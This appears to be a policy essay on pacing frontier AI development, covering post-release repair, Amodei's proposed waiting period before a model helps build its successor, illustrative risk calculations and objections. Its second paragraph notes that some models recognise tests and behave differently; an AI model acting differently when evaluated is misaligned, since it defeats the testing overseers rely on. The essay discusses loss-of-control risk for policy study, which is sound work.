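The biggest difference between a model and an organism is probably that a developer can repair a model after release. Nobody could repair the bentgrass in Oregon's irrigation ditches, but OpenAI replaced the faulty GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. Fast updates are also risky, because the fault had reached those people through an update. Open-weight models lose most of the advantage of repair, since a developer can publish a better version but cannot make people delete the old one.

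Testing is less reliable for AI models than for plants such as maize, because some models can recognise signs of a test and behave differently. A model might therefore pass every laboratory test and still misbehave in use. This strengthens the case for a monitored release, but it also weakens the evidence that starting one is safe. OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, which is why it wants to be able to pause or withdraw a model after deployment.

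Models also change much faster than crops. The British government spent almost five years on trials before deciding about herbicide-tolerant beet, and the beet was much the same plant at the end. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026. Even a well-run staged release may therefore produce findings about a model that few people still use. Those findings are useful for the next model only if the two are similar, and the next model may be much more capable if AI has helped to build it.

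### A wait before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI's abilities so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out principles for a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit independent evaluators who work inside the company. The law would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pace frontier development more generally.

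The proposed speed limit would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks it would be infeasible, would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

As a hypothetical example of what such a wait does, suppose the first new model takes six months to build and each model makes research twice as fast as the previous one did. During the wait, researchers continue with the best older model they are allowed to use.

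| Wait before a model may help with research | First model ready | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 9 months | 10.5 months | 11.3 months |
| 14 days | 6 months | 9.2 months | 11 months | 11.9 months |
| 60 days | 6 months | 10 months | 12.5 months | 14 months |
| 90 days | 6 months | 10.5 months | 13.5 months | 15 months |

Without a waiting period, the time between models halves at every step, so infinitely many models would arrive within 12 months. A fixed waiting period of any length prevents this, because no model can speed up research until its waiting period ends. This supports Amodei's claim, reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), that waiting periods would prevent progress from "accelerating out of control".

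Three waits of 90 days add up to about nine months, but they postpone the fourth model by less than four months because research continues during the waits. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which in this example postpones the fourth model by about three weeks. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said the company might lengthen it. Anthropic also postponed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights.

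Amodei's wait is cruder than Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, which a regulator revises as information arrives. Under his rule, a model that fails its tests on day 89 could start helping with research on day 91 unless another rule stopped it. Anthropic's training delay is closer to the adaptive limit, because the company says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. VandeHei and Allen describe a proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that is also closer. Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

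### What the extra time could achieve

The value of slowing down depends on where the danger comes from. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of operating a model, which adds up month by month, from the danger of building a stronger one, which depends on the size of the step. A delay leaves the world with the current model for longer, and it makes the next step safer only if someone uses the time for safety work.

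Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the current model carries a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each month and that building the next one carries a 4 per cent chance. Delaying the next model by three months for safety work adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk from the current model, so the delay reduces the total risk if that work removes more than 15 per cent of the risk of building the next model. If the current model's risk were 1 per cent a month, the work would have to remove more than 75 per cent.

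Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan uses a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control. A lab that put all its computing power into safety would halve the danger every 2.9 months. At that rate, 14 days of work would remove about 10 per cent of the danger, 60 days 38 per cent and 90 days about half. Anthropic's wait would probably achieve less, because the company would keep serving customers and developing new models during it.

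The scenario also shows how a limit on danger can conflict with a limit on delay. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a limit of roughly 1 per cent a month allows. Closing that gap takes 5.8 halvings of the danger, or about 17 months of safety work. If development may take at most 12 months longer than at full speed, it must finish within 30 months. A policy can therefore meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

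Gan finds that doing much of the safety work first helps. Because computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, a lab that starts development a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to repeat the original schedule, and it can use some of the rest for safety. At the lowest research productivity that lets this plan meet both limits, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent instead of 75, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services.

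Several pacing rules are possible, and they differ in what inspectors would have to check.

| Rule | AI Futures Project's example | What inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before research may use a new model | Nine months | Which model the researchers use |
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That nobody trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | What each computing task is for |
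| Ceiling on danger | 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month | The danger itself |

A ceiling on danger addresses the harm most directly, but inspectors would need to estimate the danger, which nobody can yet do reliably. The delay is easier to check, which is a good argument for Amodei's version, even though the length of the delay is somewhat arbitrary. Minimum shares for safety research are harder to check because some of that research also makes models more capable.

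*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers diverting computing power from customers to safety research instead of delaying models. In the same scenario, giving up 11.5 per cent of the services that customers would receive during the development period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. These figures are as uncertain as the forecasts behind them, but they suggest that a commitment to fund safety work is a more important part of the policy than the delay.

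### Objections to the proposal

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customise.

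This is a serious objection to compulsory audits and embedded evaluators, which cost about as much for a small company as for a large one. It is a weaker objection to the wait, which would mostly affect the few companies that use frontier models to build stronger ones. A law could exempt everyone else, but it would then have to define which models count as frontier models, and small open-weight models can be dangerous too.

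In September, Sacks had preferred to rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability would let companies choose how to reduce risk. But Guerreiro and colleagues found that a charge on actual damage deters an optimistic developer too little, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Liability is better suited to harms like those of the flattering GPT-4o, if the victims can show that the model caused them.

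Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's first essay on different grounds. He agreed that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was winning the race. Anthropic's later conduct partly supports both men. It delayed a model even though, by Amodei's account, leading American developers were rarely more than a few months apart. But the waiting period it chose for itself was less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei recommended for everyone.
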